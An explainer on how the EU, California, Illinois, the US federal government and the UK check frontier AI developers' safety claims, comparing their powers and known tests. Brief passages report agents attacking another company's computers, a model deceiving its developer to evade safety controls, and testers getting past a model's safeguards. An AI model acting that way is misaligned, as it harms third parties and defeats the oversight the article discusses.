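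Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, before enforcement began, an official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the AI Office has sent more requests than a purely friendly approach would suggest, but it is not publicly known to have tested any developer's answer.

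### California's "trust but verify"

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts, then recommended "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed without the audits or the shutdown requirement. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits might return under the next governor.

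*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to lawmakers' "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

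California's SB 53 gives the state much better tools for getting information from AI developers than for checking their test results. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and anyone can compare a company's published framework with its report on a new model. The attorney general can sue over false statements, and the law protects whistleblowers. But none of the six main obligations that National Law Review lists gives the state access to a model. If a developer reports that its model failed a test of weapons knowledge, the state can ask an expert whether the report is plausible, but it can't use SB 53 to demand the model and repeat the test.

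When California's frontier AI transparency law was new, the Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system and gave developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger organisations for evaluating AI, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. They regard several details as unsettled, such as how much a framework should contain and how officials should sort incident reports. Several co-authors have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another at Anthropic, one of the companies that report to it.

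Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident if it results in death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents attacked another company's computers, might not count on that ground. It could still qualify on another, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. In a September order, Newsom asked for a definition that clearly covers such cases, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He also asked experts to consider placing independent evaluators inside the companies to verify their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

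Newsom had just signed two laws on AI auditing. One creates a state registry of AI auditors, and the other lets the state approve "independent verification organizations". Under the rules described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, although Newsom's order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

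On 18 November, the experts recommended that the state set the safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, training and use. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown. The independent testing would close the main gap in SB 53, because someone outside the company would have to test its claims. None of this is law yet, and the legislature does not return until 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

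### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has already made the change that California is considering. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In 2027, the state will receive developers' statements without an auditor's opinion on them.

Under SB 53, a company that exaggerates its safety work might never hear from the state about it. In Illinois, the company will know in advance that it faces an annual audit, so employees who keep poor records will have a reason to improve them.

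How much the audit proves will depend on its depth. An auditor could confirm that a company's written procedures match its framework without running any tests. Such an audit would rank little higher than the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

Yearly audits can also find problems late. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor arrives in December, the audit may expose a false statement, but customers will have relied on that statement for ten months. The requirement is therefore better suited to checking how a company generally makes decisions than to approving individual models.

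Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's registry law, on the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators sign paid contracts with the companies they evaluate. A legal duty to be audited would reduce this conflict, because a company that dislikes its auditor would have to find another instead of going without, though it could still look for a lenient one.

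### Governments that run their own tests

A government can test models itself instead of relying on developers' reports. In the US, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's British counterpart is AISI.

The two institutes published the results of their first joint test in November 2024. Under a voluntary agreement, Anthropic let them test an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of the hacking tasks for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when it could use specialised software. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained "answers that should have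 been prevented".

The model is long out of date, but the exercise shows what a government test adds. The institutes chose the tasks, ran them and published the results, some of them unflattering, with scores for three other models for comparison. Government testers may also know things a company doesn't. An Anthropic executive told FedScoop that much of the expertise on national security threats naturally lies within government.

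AISI has since gone further with its hacking and sandbox tests, but it depends on the developers' consent. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer that expects a bad result could choose not to invite the testers, and the public might not find out until after the release.

The American centre had no leader by November 2026 and was moving closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). Closer ties might give it more influence over companies, but they could also make its findings look political, especially when it tests Chinese models or those of a company that has fallen out with the president.

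### Whether the US framework is a licence

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice.

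On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days will probably not treat such a request as optional.

Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the framework doesn't legally require developers to ask for permission, and a company could in principle refuse and challenge the government in court. It also lacks published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, so developers don't know what they have to prove. That could make it more burdensome than a formal licence for a company out of favour, and less strict for one with good connections.

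Testers get at most 30 days, which would be long enough for serious testing because it just covers the 20 working days in the AEF-1 standard. The public doesn't know how long testers usually get, what they test, or whether a bad result would stop a release. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the government was withholding information about the framework.

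The government has good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working method for making a weapon, but not to withhold which models it has tested, how many days it had to test them, or what rules it applies. Without that information, customers can't tell whether a release means that the government found no serious problem or that it didn't look. The US may be checking more models than it did in 2024, while the public learns less about each one.

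### Powers and known checks

The table shows what each authority could do and what it is publicly known to have done by early December 2026. Some checks may have taken place in private.

| Authority | What it can do | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Sent requests to more than 30 companies and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
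| European Commission, Article 92 | Order access to a model and test it | No evaluation known |
| European Commission, Article 93 | Require safeguards, restrict or recall a model | No measure known |
| California | Read reports, sue over false statements | Sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack; no check of a developer's safety report known |
| New York and Illinois | Receive reports; in Illinois, rely on auditors from 2028 | Nothing yet, since the laws take effect in 2027 |
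| US federal government | Test models that developers submit; use export controls | Forced the withdrawal of two models; has kept its work under the framework secret |
| UK AISI | Test models with the developer's consent | Tested several models before release and published results |

AISI has the least legal authority but has published the most direct evidence about models. The Commission has the strongest powers to inspect a model but has so far used only its power to request written information. This is partly because AISI has been testing models since 2023, while the Commission's powers are four months old. A regulator will also usually ask questions before ordering access, so that it knows what to look for.

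### How much checking is enough

The case for light checking is strongest where a regulator would have to approve a model before release. Developers release new versions every few weeks, and a regulator with a few dozen experts would quickly fall behind. It would have to delay releases or approve models it hadn't properly examined. Fixed rules can also become outdated. For example, a law from 2024 might have required developers to let a monitor read the model's written reasoning, a check that has since become less reliable.

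Expertise is scarce everywhere, so if the AI Office hires ten good evaluators from non-profits, the total amount of testing may hardly change. The need for secrecy is another reason for restraint, because each additional organisation that holds a model's weights or a detailed account of its dangerous abilities is another target for thieves.

In November 2026, a group of European organisations, politicians and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The group wants the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan likewise says that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework".

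Recent incidents support the view that someone has to inspect the systems themselves, or at least the logs. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, and the companies had missed some of what their own agents did. Higher fines or longer forms would not have fixed that.

A regulator could check more without requiring approval in advance by picking a few claims at random from each report and demanding the evidence behind them. If one in twenty of a developer's claims were false, checking ten at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one false claim. Over four reports, with ten checks each, the chance would rise to 87 per cent. A small team could do this without having to delay a release.

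The Commission could start now by using Article 91 to request the raw results of one safety test or the chip logs for one week of training. California would need a new law to get the same evidence routinely. Either would still need to be able to recognise a false record, which for the most important claims means rerunning the test.
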